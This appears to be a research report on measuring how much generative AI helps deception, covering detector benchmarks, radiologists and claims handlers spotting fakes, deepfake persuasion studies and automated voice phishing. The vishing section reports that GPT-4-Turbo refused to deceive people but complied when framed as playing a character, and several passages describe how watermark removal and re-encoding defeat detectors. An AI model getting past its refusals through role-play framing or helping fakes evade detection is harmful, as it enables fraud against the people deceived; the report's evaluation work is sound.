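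The 15 AI models did worse than the students. On average they caught 31.2% of the fakes, and only 10.5% when Yang and colleagues allowed them to flag no more than 5% of real images. When a model judged a fake to be real, its explanation mentioned the structured layout 66% of the time. A model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it reached its answer, but if AI models treat a tidy layout as a sign of authenticity, they may also overrate how usable a neatly laid-out forgery is.

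Detection also depended on the apparent source of the image. The commercial AI models' detection rate was 11 percentage points lower for fakes that looked like photographs of a screen than for clean digital files, and 9 points higher for fakes that looked like faxes. A test that uses only clean files could miss the format in which fakes are hardest to detect.

In TextFake, Zhang and colleagues matched real and generated images of text in 28 languages by topic and by the proportion of screenshots to paper documents. None of the 17 detection methods they tested exceeded 80% accuracy. Text seemed to be a large part of the problem. GPT-5.4 detected 93.3% of GPT Image 2's pictures of ordinary scenes without text, but only 37.8% of the text-heavy fakes. The two sets also differ in other ways, so text can't be assumed to account for the whole gap.

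Some of TextFake's figures call for caution. The scores for GPT Image 2 are identical to those for the whole benchmark, so probably all the fakes in the main set came from that model and the other three generators supplied separate sets. Gemini's overall score of 77.9% also doesn't match the average of its scores on real images (93.4%) and generated ones (55.1%), which is about 74%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TextRich*, included receipts as one of six categories in a set of 12,095 images and found that detectors' performance varied substantially between categories. An average that also covers posters, tables and screenshots could hide a complete failure on receipts, so an evaluator interested in receipts should look for separate results on them.

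*AI-generated Images Challenge Visual Trust in High-risk Scenarios* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SafeIMG, which covers high-risk imagery. Like TextFake, SafeIMG tests the ability to recognise an image as synthetic. Zhu and colleagues point out that recognising an image as synthetic doesn't establish that it serves a harmful function.

*Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports an earlier experiment in which one group judged everyday scenes and another judged sensitive, high-stakes scenes. The first group caught 58.3% of the generated images and the second caught 39.6%. Their overall accuracy was 69.2% and 59.5%, respectively. If half the images were real, both groups recognised about 80% of the real ones, so the second group wasn't simply more inclined to call images real. However, different people judged different pictures, so the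 result can't show that high stakes make people worse at the task.

The same participants said which way they leaned when they couldn't decide. In the high-stakes group, 89% said they would assume the image was AI-generated, although the group had missed most of the fakes. An insurer therefore shouldn't rely on its staff's own account of how suspicious they are.

### Radiologists who had no warning

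A radiologist's reading of an X-ray can decide an injury claim. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal *Radiology*, describes an experiment by Tordjman and colleagues. They tested 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, at first without telling them what the study was about. The experiment used 264 X-rays, half real and half fake, in two sets. One set covered several parts of the body, and its fakes were made by GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT's images. The other contained only chest X-rays, and its fakes were made by RoentGen, a specialised open-source model.

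The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT images, then said whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41% of them spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew the set contained fakes, they sorted 75% of the images correctly on average. Individual scores for the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92%.

The 41% detection figure from before the warning appears to be a share of radiologists, since it matches seven out of 17, while the 75% figure from after it is a share of images. The difference between them therefore doesn't measure how much the warning improved detection. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a commentary on deepfakes aimed at clinicians, confuses the two measures and says that the radiologists identified 41% of the synthetic images. With only 17 participants, the share of radiologists who would notice could plausibly be anywhere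 from 18% to 67%.

Even so, about ten specialists examined synthetic X-rays closely enough to rate them and didn't mention AI. The fakes may have been easier to notice in this task than at work, because rating technical quality draws attention to the image itself, whereas a radiologist assessing an injury claim is looking for the fracture. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both real and synthetic images. A convincing fake fracture would therefore usually lead to the diagnosis the forger wanted.

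More experienced radiologists were no better at spotting the fakes, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. GPT-4o's image generator is now several releases old. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later blinded test of radiologists on images from GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image.

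If specialists can miss fakes in their own field when nobody warns them, a panel of students who have been warned can't substitute for those specialists. The most useful participants are the people who normally make the decision, tested while doing their normal work.

### A test at the claims desk

A test in an insurer's live claims department can use the same handlers many times because the tester never has to ask them about AI. The insurer's system already records whether they pay, query or refuse each claim.

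The insurer would first tell its staff that test claims may arrive sometime during the year, as companies do with simulated phishing emails. It would also promise not to use the results against individual handlers. The notice is still a warning, but a much weaker one than announcing that half the receipts are fake.

Before the test begins, the team prepares 600 claims for broken laptops. In 200, the receipt is genuine and comes from a volunteer who bought a laptop. In another 200, someone playing the policyholder made the receipt with the generator, within the agreed limits on time, money and attempts. In the last 200, someone with the same time and money made the receipt with an ordinary photo editor. Each group needs many different receipts. The shop has to agree to have its receipts imitated and to use its real sales records to answer calls from claims handlers.

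The insurer then mixes 100 test claims a month into its normal work, among several thousand real ones. The test takes six months. Handlers can zoom in, run the screening software, phone the shop or ask for a bank statement. When they approve a test claim, the system records the approval and blocks the payment.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Receipt | Claims | Approved | Refused because the receipt looked wrong | Refused because the shop had no record |
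|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0 |
| Made with the generator | 200 | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| Made with a photo editor | 200 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Handlers approved 60% of claims with generated receipts and 40% of claims with edited receipts, an uplift of 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about 10 to 30 points, and would be wider if it accounted for differences between handlers and between receipts.

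The generated receipts looked as convincing as the genuine ones, since handlers refused 20 of each on appearance. In a laboratory test that showed people only the receipts, the two would have been indistinguishable, and researchers might have predicted from the result that the insurer would pay 90% of the claims. It paid fewer because handlers checked with the shop about a third of the forgeries that looked genuine. If they had checked every claim, they would have approved no forgeries of either kind, and the uplift would have been zero.

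The genuine claims in the test reveal how often handlers turn away honest customers, which in this example was one in ten. If an insurer responded to the test by telling staff to look harder at receipts, they might turn away more honest customers and catch few extra forgeries. Phoning the shop would catch the forgeries without turning away more honest customers.

The approval rates cover only receipts that the forger thought worth sending, so the team also has to record the sessions that produced none. If 80% of sessions with the generator and 50% of those with the photo editor produced a receipt worth sending, the overall success rates would be 48% and 20%, an uplift of 28 points instead of 20.

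Few insurers may agree to such a test, and six months is a long time when new generators appear every few weeks. A quicker alternative would be to hire experienced claims handlers for a day and give each 40 files, one or two of them forged, in a copy of a claims system, with a working phone line to the shop. The handlers would know it was an exercise but not its purpose, and they could still refuse to pay until someone at the shop had found a record of the sale.

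## Using automatic detectors to score a generator

A detector is software that scores how likely an item is to be machine-generated. It can score thousands of clips overnight, while testing a generator on people takes weeks of recruiting and a trial in an insurer's claims department takes months. However, a detector's failure to separate a generator's output from real recordings is not reliable evidence that the generator is dangerous, nor is success reliable evidence that it is safe, because the score also depends on the detector, the state of the file and the real items used for comparison.

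### AUC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

Most studies report AUC, as Firc and colleagues did for face swaps. For a random pair of one generated and one real item,

AUC = P(generated item scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Suppose a detector gives three generated clips scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three real clips scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The generated clip scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one generated and one real clip, so the AUC is 78%. Guessing would give 50%. AUC is equivalent to viewers' accuracy when they see such a pair and pick out the fake, so a d′ of 1.0, roughly what RA-Bench's reviewers achieved, corresponds to an AUC of about 76%.

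AUC averages over every possible threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. Many studies therefore also report the detection rate at 5% false alarms. The tester sets the threshold so that only 5% of real items exceed it, and then counts the share of generated items that do. A d′ of 1.0 would give

Φ(1.0 − 1.64) ≈ 26%

At a 5% false-alarm rate, a detector that guesses at random catches about 5% of fakes. Suppose a platform checks 100,000 clips, of which 1,000 are fake. Flagging one clip in twenty at random would catch about 50 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 4,950 real clips. A detector that catches 4.6% of fakes at the same false-alarm rate would catch 46.

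### Seven detectors on RA-Bench

Liang and colleagues ran seven existing detectors on RA-Bench's crisis footage. On earlier test sets, these detectors had AUCs of 67.6% to 98.6%. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 43.9% to 57.3%, depending on the generator. The table averages each detector's results over the nine generators.

| Detector | AUC on an earlier set | AUC on RA-Bench | Fakes caught at 5% false alarms |
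|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 92.9% | 61.1% | 13.5% |
| DeCoF | 81.5% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| ReStraV | 98.6% | 56.3% | 7.1% |
| NPR | 67.6% | 52.2% | 4.4% |
| CNNSpot | 81.4% | 44.4% | 4.2% |
| D3 | 77.7% | 43.5% | 5.0% |
| UnivFD | 89.9% | 40.7% | 1.0% |

ForgeLens and DeCoF have almost the same AUC, but ForgeLens detects nearly five times as many fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector can rank most fakes above most real clips and still give its highest scores to real ones. ReStraV had an AUC of 67.4% on Kling's clips but detected none of them at a 5% false-alarm rate.

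Averaged over the seven detectors and nine generators, the detection rate was 5.4%. It was 4.6% when Liang and colleagues gave more weight to the generators with the most clips that fooled all five reviewers. Neither figure is meaningfully different from the 5% that guessing would give.

In 26 of the 63 pairings of a detector with a generator, the AUC was below 50%, which means that the detector usually gave the real clip the higher score for being fake. CNNSpot's AUC was 15.9% on clips that Wan 2.2 had made from text alone. Reversing its scores would raise the AUC to 84.1%, so the clips differed from real footage in ways that the software could measure. The low AUC therefore doesn't show that these clips are more realistic than clips with an AUC of 50%, which the detector separates from real footage no better than chance. A tester who wanted to reverse the scores would first have to establish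 their direction on a separate set of clips.

Detectors might still be useful for ranking generators, even if their scores are poor. Ranking the nine generators by the seven detectors' average AUC gives a fairly similar order to ranking them by how often reviewers caught them, with a rank correlation of 0.73. For individual detectors, the correlation ranges from 0.15 to 0.55, so a tester who had used just one would have learned much less. The 0.73 is also uncertain, because it is based on only nine generators and their average AUCs are all close to what guessing would give.

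Other kinds of detector can also disagree with these seven. The seven did worst on clips from Runway Gen-4.5, with an average AUC of 43.9%, but the general-purpose model Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on Runway's clips than on those of any other generator except LTX-2.3.

### Scores that change while the generator stays the same

Some detectors are language models that developers have trained to recognise generated video. One, Skyra, receives 16 frames from each clip, labelled with their times. Liang and colleagues used Wan 2.2 to make two sets of clips from the same scenes and prompts. One version of Skyra flagged 33.8% of the clips in the set with varied lengths, and 96.4% in the set where every clip lasted about five seconds.

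To find out why, they replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged. Before the change, Skyra's detection rate was 48.6 percentage points higher for generated clips that ended at exactly 5.00 seconds than for other generated clips. Afterwards, the gap was 1.5 points, and Skyra's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on real and on generated clips, had dropped from 68.5% to 54.4%. In the data that Skyra's developers had released, ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with whether a clip was real or generated, so the model had probably learned to use clip length as a clue.

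With the times visible, Skyra flagged 72.8% of Kling's clips and only 22.5% of Hailuo's. A tester who relied on those scores would have concluded that Hailuo's clips were much harder to detect, but RA-Bench's reviewers found Kling's harder to catch. With frame numbers, Skyra flagged 62.5% of Kling's clips and 56.6% of Hailuo's, but it also flagged 45% of real clips.

The wording of a request can matter just as much when the detector is a general-purpose model. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B flagged 19.7% of generated clips when Liang and colleagues asked only for a verdict, and 97.8% when they asked for a diagnosis first. GPT-5.5 flagged less than 5% with every wording because it labelled almost all clips real. When it rated the clips on a scale, it ranked generated clips above real ones 62% of the time, so its low detection rate was partly due to a high threshold for labelling a clip as generated.

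Sharing a video online also changes the file. Liang and colleagues simulated this with 150 real clips and their generated counterparts by re-encoding every clip, halving its resolution, reducing it to eight frames per second and adding an invented news badge. They tested five set-ups: two versions of Skyra, each with times and then with frame numbers, and a similar detector called BusterX++. On average, these caught 46.0% of the fakes before the changes and 1.4% afterwards. Because they then called almost every clip real, balanced accuracy fell only from 59.5% to 47.1%. Reporting that measure alone would have hidden the drop in fakes caught.

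These results do not show that the clips had become more convincing. Adding only the badge to re-encoded clips cut detection from 29.9% to 14.0% without altering the scene. Among the seven older detectors, ForgeLens's AUC dropped from 61.6% to 35.6% while DeCoF's rose slightly, and the detectors' ranking before the changes had almost no relation to their ranking afterwards.

Giving a generator a real photograph to start from seems to have opposite effects on the two families of detector. A real first frame made Wan 2.2's clips harder for the language-model detectors to catch, but it raised the older detectors' average AUC from 33.4% to 50.9%. A tester who used only the older detectors might conclude that the photograph had made the fakes easier to spot.

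An AUC far below 50% also means the clips differ measurably from real ones, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. The real first frame moved the AUCs of all seven older detectors closer to 50%, which suggests the clips had become harder to separate from real footage. Adding a real last frame had mixed effects on these detectors. *DF26* (2026), another video benchmark, likewise found that both people and detectors had more trouble with video made from an image than with video made from text.

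### A strong generator or a weak detector?

Speech provides the clearest evidence that poor detection can result from weaknesses in the detector. For *RADAR Challenge 2026*, Luong, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 102,726 real and synthetic recordings in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese. The synthetic speech came from ten systems, including ElevenLabs, Cartesia, OpenAI and Fish Audio. The researchers then compressed many of the recordings or added noise, music and echo, as might happen when people share audio.

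The challenge scored detectors by equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings. Guessing gives 50%. On the same recordings, an off-the-shelf detector trained on data from 2019 scored 42.6%, and the best team's detector scored 5.10%. Someone who tried only the off-the-shelf detector could have wrongly concluded that modern synthetic speech was close to undetectable.

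The best team's result doesn't make the speech safe, because a person answering the phone doesn't have a detector trained for the task. Teams could train on any public data that didn't overlap with the development set, and they had practised on 44,034 labelled recordings with similar distortions. Good results in the practice round also didn't guarantee good results in the final. The team with the lowest error rate in the English practice round, 1.27%, had an error rate of 5.67% in the multilingual final, while another team rose from tenth place to third. Luong and colleagues published only overall results, so we can't tell which of the ten speech systems was hardest to detect.

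Video detectors can also fail when the material changes. In *DF26*, two detectors with AUCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on an earlier set of face swaps and similar fakes dropped to 49.8% and 63.1%. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that detectors designed for faces did much worse on general video, and general-purpose detectors did much worse on faces. A low score on crisis footage may therefore mean only that the tester chose a detector designed for faces.

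Fakes found in circulation are a harder test than most laboratory sets. Deepfake-Eval-2024 collects deepfakes that people shared on social media during 2024. Open-source detectors lost about half their AUC on it, and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). A detector that lost half of a 95% AUC would do no better than guessing. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that the commercial products were much less accurate than their vendors had advertised.

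These results are useful for judging a detector before relying on it. They are much less useful for judging any one generator, because the fakes came from many tools, had been recopied many times, and date from 2024. Hany Farid, one of the researchers behind the earlier experiment with ElevenLabs clones, said that deepfakes now evade tools he created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026). The fakes may be better, the tools may be out of date, or both may be true.

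### Fakes that fool people and fakes that fool software

Even a good detector could miss different items from the ones people miss. Liang and colleagues tested this on the 633 generated clips that all five reviewers had called real. Gemini caught 34.3% of them, so it did not miss all the same clips as the reviewers. But it would have caught 49.9% of an ordinary selection of clips from the same mix of generators, so the clips that fooled people were harder for Gemini too.

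The older detectors' average AUC was 47.5% on the clips that fooled people and 49.5% on the ordinary selection. Their performance on the ordinary clips was already close to chance (50%), so it had little room to get worse.

A tester who used Gemini to discard "obvious" fakes would therefore throw out many of the clips that people found most convincing. Conversely, people can notice an impossible event, such as a tomato that keeps its shape after someone slices it, in a clip whose pixels contain no signs of generation that software can detect.

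### Scoring generators by whom they fool

Several projects have scored generators by how well they fool a detector. In *VideoASMR-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used ASMR videos, which are close-up recordings of soothing actions such as cutting, brushing and whispering. They collected 1,500 real clips and generated 2,235 fakes. A generator's score was the share of its clips that AI models flagged as fake, averaged over two GPT models and two Gemini models, so a lower score was better.

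Google's Veo 3.1-Fast did best: the detectors flagged only 12.5% of its clips. They flagged 46.6% of Sora 2's clips, but those carried a visible watermark. Once the researchers removed it, the detectors flagged only 16.6%, and Sora 2 moved from eleventh place to fourth among the 13 combinations of generator and settings. The two Gemini detectors accounted for most of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Flash had mostly relied on the watermark, flagging 95.8% of the clips with it and 25.0% of those without it.

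Ten human annotators did better than these AI models, judging 87.5% of clips correctly on average and 81.3% in the test with Veo 3.1-Fast, so a generator that evades the models doesn't necessarily deceive viewers. The exact human figure is doubtful, because another score in the same table seems too low for an even mix of real and generated clips. If most of the clips were real, annotators could have scored well partly by answering "real".

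The scoring rule has a similar weakness because it doesn't account for how models classify real clips. A model that always answered "real" would give every generator a perfect score of 0%. Most of the models leaned toward answering "real", and adding another like them to the panel would make every generator look more deceptive.

NIST's GenAI programme pairs teams that build generators with teams that build detectors. Its only published results so far are for text. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) covers six outside teams whose systems summarised collections of articles and 11 teams that tried to tell the summaries from human ones. Some generators' summaries passed as human with most detectors, but some detectors recognised the summaries of almost every generator, so a generator's result depended heavily on which detectors it was tested against.

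NIST counts an AUC of 50% or less as a success for the generator. That rule combines two achievements that Iyer and colleagues describe separately. A generator can produce text that detectors score the same as human writing, which gives an AUC of about 50%, or text that a detector scores as more human than actual human writing, which gives a lower AUC. In one pairing of generator and detector, the AUC was 0.8%. The generator had completely defeated that detector, but its summaries were still distinguishable from human writing, because reversing the detector's labels would separate the two almost perfectly.

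Detectors generally improved over the pilot's three rounds, although each round used a different test set. A generator's score can therefore get worse even if the generator doesn't change, so it is meaningful only alongside the date and a list of the detectors used.

NIST has also planned tests for other media. Its *GenAI Image Generators Specification* describes a 2025 pilot in which generator teams were to make realistic pictures from written descriptions. In October 2026, however, the NIST programme page listed image and audio challenges as upcoming and gave no image results. Challenges on text and on image watermarks were under way. In the new text challenge, detectors must also predict what share of the public would believe a text's main message, according to NIST's *GenAI* page. This is sensible because readers may believe a message even if they can tell a machine wrote it.

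Speech researchers have tried similar contests. China's ADD challenges included a generation task in 2022 and 2023, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). In the 2026 ImageCLEF contest, each team imitated 16 speakers, and the organisers multiplied a score for audio quality and likeness by a score for evading detectors:

score = quality × (0.7 × evasion of other teams' detectors + 0.3 × evasion of the organisers' detectors)

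Multiplying the two prevents a team from winning with unintelligible noise that happens to confuse the software. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) describe their winning entry in *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection*. It evaded the other teams' detectors 61% of the time and the organisers' 56%. Their own detector caught every fake that any team had submitted, but it also wrongly flagged 11% of one set of real recordings. A generator can therefore evade detectors about 60% of the time on average even when one detector catches all of its fakes.

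### How to run a detector test

Scoring a generator with an automatic detector works when the attacker's target is itself a detector. If an insurer's screening software, set to the insurer's own threshold, passes 70% of the generated receipts, then 70% is the right success rate for that step of the attack. The result applies only to that version of the software and does not measure whether the receipts would fool a claims handler.

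For any other purpose, the tester needs several detectors of different kinds, including some designed for the type of material under test. The tester should first check that each detector works by running it on the same scenes made with an older generator that the detector is supposed to recognise. If the detector fails on those as well, its failure on the new generator is uninformative.

The tester should report each detector's result separately. An average is useful for comparing generators, but the best detector's result is better evidence of whether any measurable signs of generation remain. Picking the best of seven after seeing the results will overstate its accuracy, so the tester should choose it using half of the scenes and report its performance on the other half.

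Real and generated items must be matched as carefully as in a test on people, including identical encoding. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* mentions later research showing that differences in compression and resolution had distorted results even on GenImage, a set of millions of pictures. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) offers a way to look for such problems by training a very simple classifier on the output of a general-purpose model not designed for forensics. If the classifier does well, a specialised detector's high score on the same items is weak evidence of forensic skill.

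The tester should also remove timestamps and file names, then run the detector on every file twice, once on the clean version and once after the processing the scenario's channel would apply. For a clip on social media, that means uploading it to a private account and downloading it again, if the platform's rules allow. The real clips have to go through the same steps, or the detector may just learn to recognise the platform's compression.

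The threshold needs its own large set of real items. If five of 100 real clips exceed the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1.6% to 11%. With 50 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%. Extra scenes are a better use of money than extra versions of the same scene, at least for estimating averages. When Liang and colleagues generated every scene three times with four downloadable models, the seven detectors' average AUC for each model changed by about one percentage point at most.

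A watermark is a safeguard, so testers should report its effect in a separate column. The simplest approach is to ask the developer for unmarked output and test the same items with and without the mark. If the developer refuses, the tester can report results only for marked output, and shouldn't treat a high detection rate as evidence that the generator makes poor fakes. The unmarked result matters more for downloadable models because users may be able to switch the watermark off.

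Testers can use detector scores to help decide which outputs to show to people, as long as they don't drop everything the detectors flagged. Half of the sample could be outputs that most detectors missed, and half could be drawn at random from all outputs. Only the random half should count towards the generator's overall deception rate, because the other half isn't typical of what the generator produces.

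## Testing what deceived people believe and do

Detection tests don't measure what people do afterwards. A father may believe that a cloned voice on the phone is his daughter's but have no money to send. A woman may suspect that a clip of a flooded hospital is generated and still forward it to her sister in case it is real.

To measure belief, the tester should ask whether viewers believe the claim that a clip supports, such as that the hospital has flooded, as well as whether they think the clip is real. Suppose someone posts a genuine clip of a 2019 flood with a caption that places it in today's storm. A viewer who calls the clip real is correct but may still leave home unnecessarily.

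### Designing the experiment

The tester randomly assigns people to groups. One group could watch the generated clip of the hospital, a second could read the same false claim in a text post, a third could watch a fake clip making that claim from an older generator, and a fourth could see nothing about the hospital. Comparing the first group with the fourth shows the clip's total effect, and comparing the first with the second and third shows the uplift.

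The outcome a study measures should be as close to the attacker's goal as ethics allow. To measure sharing, researchers can build a mock social media feed with a share button that participants can click but that sends nothing. To measure disclosure, they can give participants invented passwords to guard. To measure payment, they can give everyone a $5 bonus, count how much each person donates to a fake appeal, and refund the donations afterwards.

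Detecting small changes in behaviour requires large groups. A tester needs about 3,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the sharing rate from 10% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level, but only about 200 per group to detect a rise from 10% to 20%.

A follow-up some days later shows whether the effect lasts, but it conflicts with debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what was fake. Debriefing participants immediately prevents researchers from measuring how long the false belief would have lasted, but waiting a week gives participants time to repeat the claim. Making the claim about an invented hospital limits that damage. The tester should also ask about the claim again after the debriefing, because telling people that a video is fake doesn't always undo its effect.

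### When people know the video is fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, measured how much a deepfake still influences people who have been warned. In the largest of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a video in which an invented local official, John Carter, seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw the real video of an actor's performance, and others saw a version with a different actor's face swapped in. Before watching, they received no warning, a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. A comparison group saw the real video with slot-machine noise covering the confession.

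The table shows the share of each group who judged Carter guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Real, confession covered by noise | 10.4% | – | – |

The deepfake added 76 percentage points without a warning and 37 with the specific warning, compared with the group who couldn't hear the confession, so the warning removed about half of the effect. This estimate is rough because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning, and the true share for that group could be from about 31% to 63%.

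Some participants didn't believe the warning. But among those who were warned and agreed that the clip was a deepfake, about half still relied on the video: 28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third, in which a vegan influencer seemed to admit eating meat. The characters were fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of a story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations like this.

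*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A specific warning again reduced the video's effect without eliminating it. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness as either a respected doctor or a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The video still had half as much effect on participants who got the warning and heard about the convictions as on those who got no warning and heard that the witness was a respected doctor.

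A fake with no warning label can also do damage even if people don't find it credible. In *Beyond Credibility*, an experiment with 802 people, participants found a deepfake of a politician unconvincing, but it still gave them a false belief and lowered their opinion of the politician.

Neither Clark and Lewandowsky nor Spearing and colleagues included a group that read the accusation as text. Their results show that an accusation can keep influencing people despite a warning, but a written accusation might have done so just as much, so the results aren't evidence of uplift from the generator.

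### Video compared with text

In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 7,609 Americans to watch a clip, read a detailed transcript of it or receive nothing. They repeated this for several clips from a set of 72 political advertisements and videos about COVID-19.

People who watched a clip were more likely to believe that its events had happened than people who read the transcript, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 videos. The average viewer was more convinced than about 60% of readers. Video's advantage over the transcript was smaller for changing attitudes, at 0.08 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.11 for the COVID-19 videos, and for willingness to share, at 0.08 in both studies. Compared with seeing neither, reading the transcript shifted attitudes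 by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively, about half of the video's total effect.

These clips were genuine, so the study can't show what happens when the events are invented. Christopher Lucas of Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) and two colleagues tested that in 2020 with a made-up scandal about the presidential candidate Elizabeth Warren. About 42% of participants believed it as a deepfake video, 44% as fake audio and 42% as text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). An evaluator who tested only the video would have reported a serious danger and missed that video was no more deceptive than text.

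Other experiments have found that video has more effect than text. Dan (2025) tested fake scandals on 2,085 people and found that videos substantially damaged the target's reputation while text did not (*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*). For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, researchers had a first-year student quickly make political deepfakes with easily available tools. According to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, 6% of people who read about an invented event falsely remembered it, compared with 14% of those who saw or heard a deepfake and 25% when the deepfake came from a paid service. The deepfakes modestly affected political attitudes for one story and had no effect for the other.

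The difference between 14% and 25% suggests that the quality of the fake matters, so the zero uplift found in 2020 may not hold for current generators. But newer technology doesn't guarantee a stronger reaction. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), an experiment on international relations, compared four formats, two of them plain text, and the AI-generated video did not produce the strongest emotional responses.

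All of these comparisons may underestimate video's effect. David Rand, who worked on the study of 72 clips, points out in MIT News' *Is watching believing?* that video might capture more attention than text in a news feed. Experiments that show every participant the text can't detect this. A tester could instead let people scroll freely and record which posts they stop at.

### Who shares a generated video

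*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how sharing relates to overconfidence. The researchers showed 973 Americans 18 silent videos of everyday scenes, half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. After each video, participants said whether it was AI-generated, how certain they were, and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. They judged 62.5% of the videos correctly, with an average d′ of 0.66.

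On average, participants overestimated their rank relative to other people by 12.8 percentile points. Their average certainty of 64% was close to their actual accuracy, but the lowest-scoring quarter got only 45% of the videos right and felt 62% certain.

When the researchers considered several kinds of overconfidence together, only excess certainty about individual videos was clearly linked to willingness to share. An increase of one standard deviation in this certainty, about 20 percentage points, was associated with a 0.33-point rise in willingness to share, a small change on a seven-point scale where the average answer was 2.4.

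Excess certainty went with more willingness to share when participants thought a video was real, but with less when they thought it was generated. A habit of picking high numbers on every scale could explain the first result but wouldn't explain the second. Xue and colleagues stress that the results are correlational, and that asking about a video's source may have affected the answers about sharing. A tester could check for this effect by asking half of the participants only whether they would share each video.

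Belief and sharing are separate steps in the success chain, and the same safeguard can affect them differently. Clark and Lewandowsky cite a study in which AI labels reduced belief in online content but had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with it.

### Automated calls that ask for information

For *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), researchers built a voice phishing ("vishing") system that made live phone calls by itself. Google software transcribed what the person said, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo wrote a reply, and an ElevenLabs voice spoke it. The language model refused when the researchers told it to deceive people, but cooperated when they asked it to play a character who needed the information.

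The researchers recruited people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. Each of the 240 participants played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls, one of which was an attack. The attacker asked for the chief executive's phone number or the secretary's password or social security number, all fictitious. In total, 124 participants (52%) disclosed what the attacker wanted. The disclosure rate was highest for the phone number (61%), followed by the social security number (50%) and the password (44%).

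| Instructions to the secretary | Disclosed |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
| The same, with examples of sensitive information | 38% |
| The same, plus a report of earlier phone attacks on the company | 33% |

The system could get information from people without passing as human. When the researchers revealed that the callers were automated, 82% of participants said they had realised this immediately or after a few exchanges. At least 81 of the 124 people who gave away information must have been in this group, even if everyone who hadn't noticed also disclosed something. Some may have claimed this only in hindsight, or noticed only during one of the harmless calls. Still, a test of whether the voice sounded human would have been a poor guide to whether the attack worked.

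The 52% disclosure rate is probably too high for real employees, because participants had nothing to lose by giving away an invented password and their job was to be helpful. Of the 116 who disclosed nothing, 48 deflected the request, for example by suggesting email or a colleague instead. The study also had no human callers, so it can't show whether automation raised or lowered the attack's success rate.

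*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) added human callers but used recordings and transcripts instead of live calls. Across five scams, 16.5% of 4,100 Americans said they would or might comply. The highest rate, 36.1%, was for a cloned voice playing a sister in distress. Human voices reached 32.6% with a donation request and 24.1% with a scam about a grandmother, according to the researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*. Each of the experiment's 37 versions had only about 110 participants, so the 36.1% has a margin of error of about 9 points. It also includes people who were unsure, many of whom might never have paid.

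How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human it sounded. AI's main advantage was its lower cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a scammer paying US wages would lose $27 an hour, while one using Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs would earn $1 to $3 an hour. At that rate, recovering the cost of building the software would take 226 to 655 days of continuous calls. These small profits could disappear if people are less willing to pay than they say.

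A stronger experiment would combine the two designs, with humans, an older system and a new one making live calls to randomly assigned participants.

### OpenAI's 2024 test of a persuasive voice

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o, which could hold spoken conversations, could change people's political opinions. According to News Arena India, audio clips made by the model were 78% as effective as clips made by people, and conversations with it were 65% as effective as conversations with people. The *GPT-4o System Card* accompanied the model's safety assessment, in which OpenAI rated the voice a low risk and the text a medium risk. OpenAI has since dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks.

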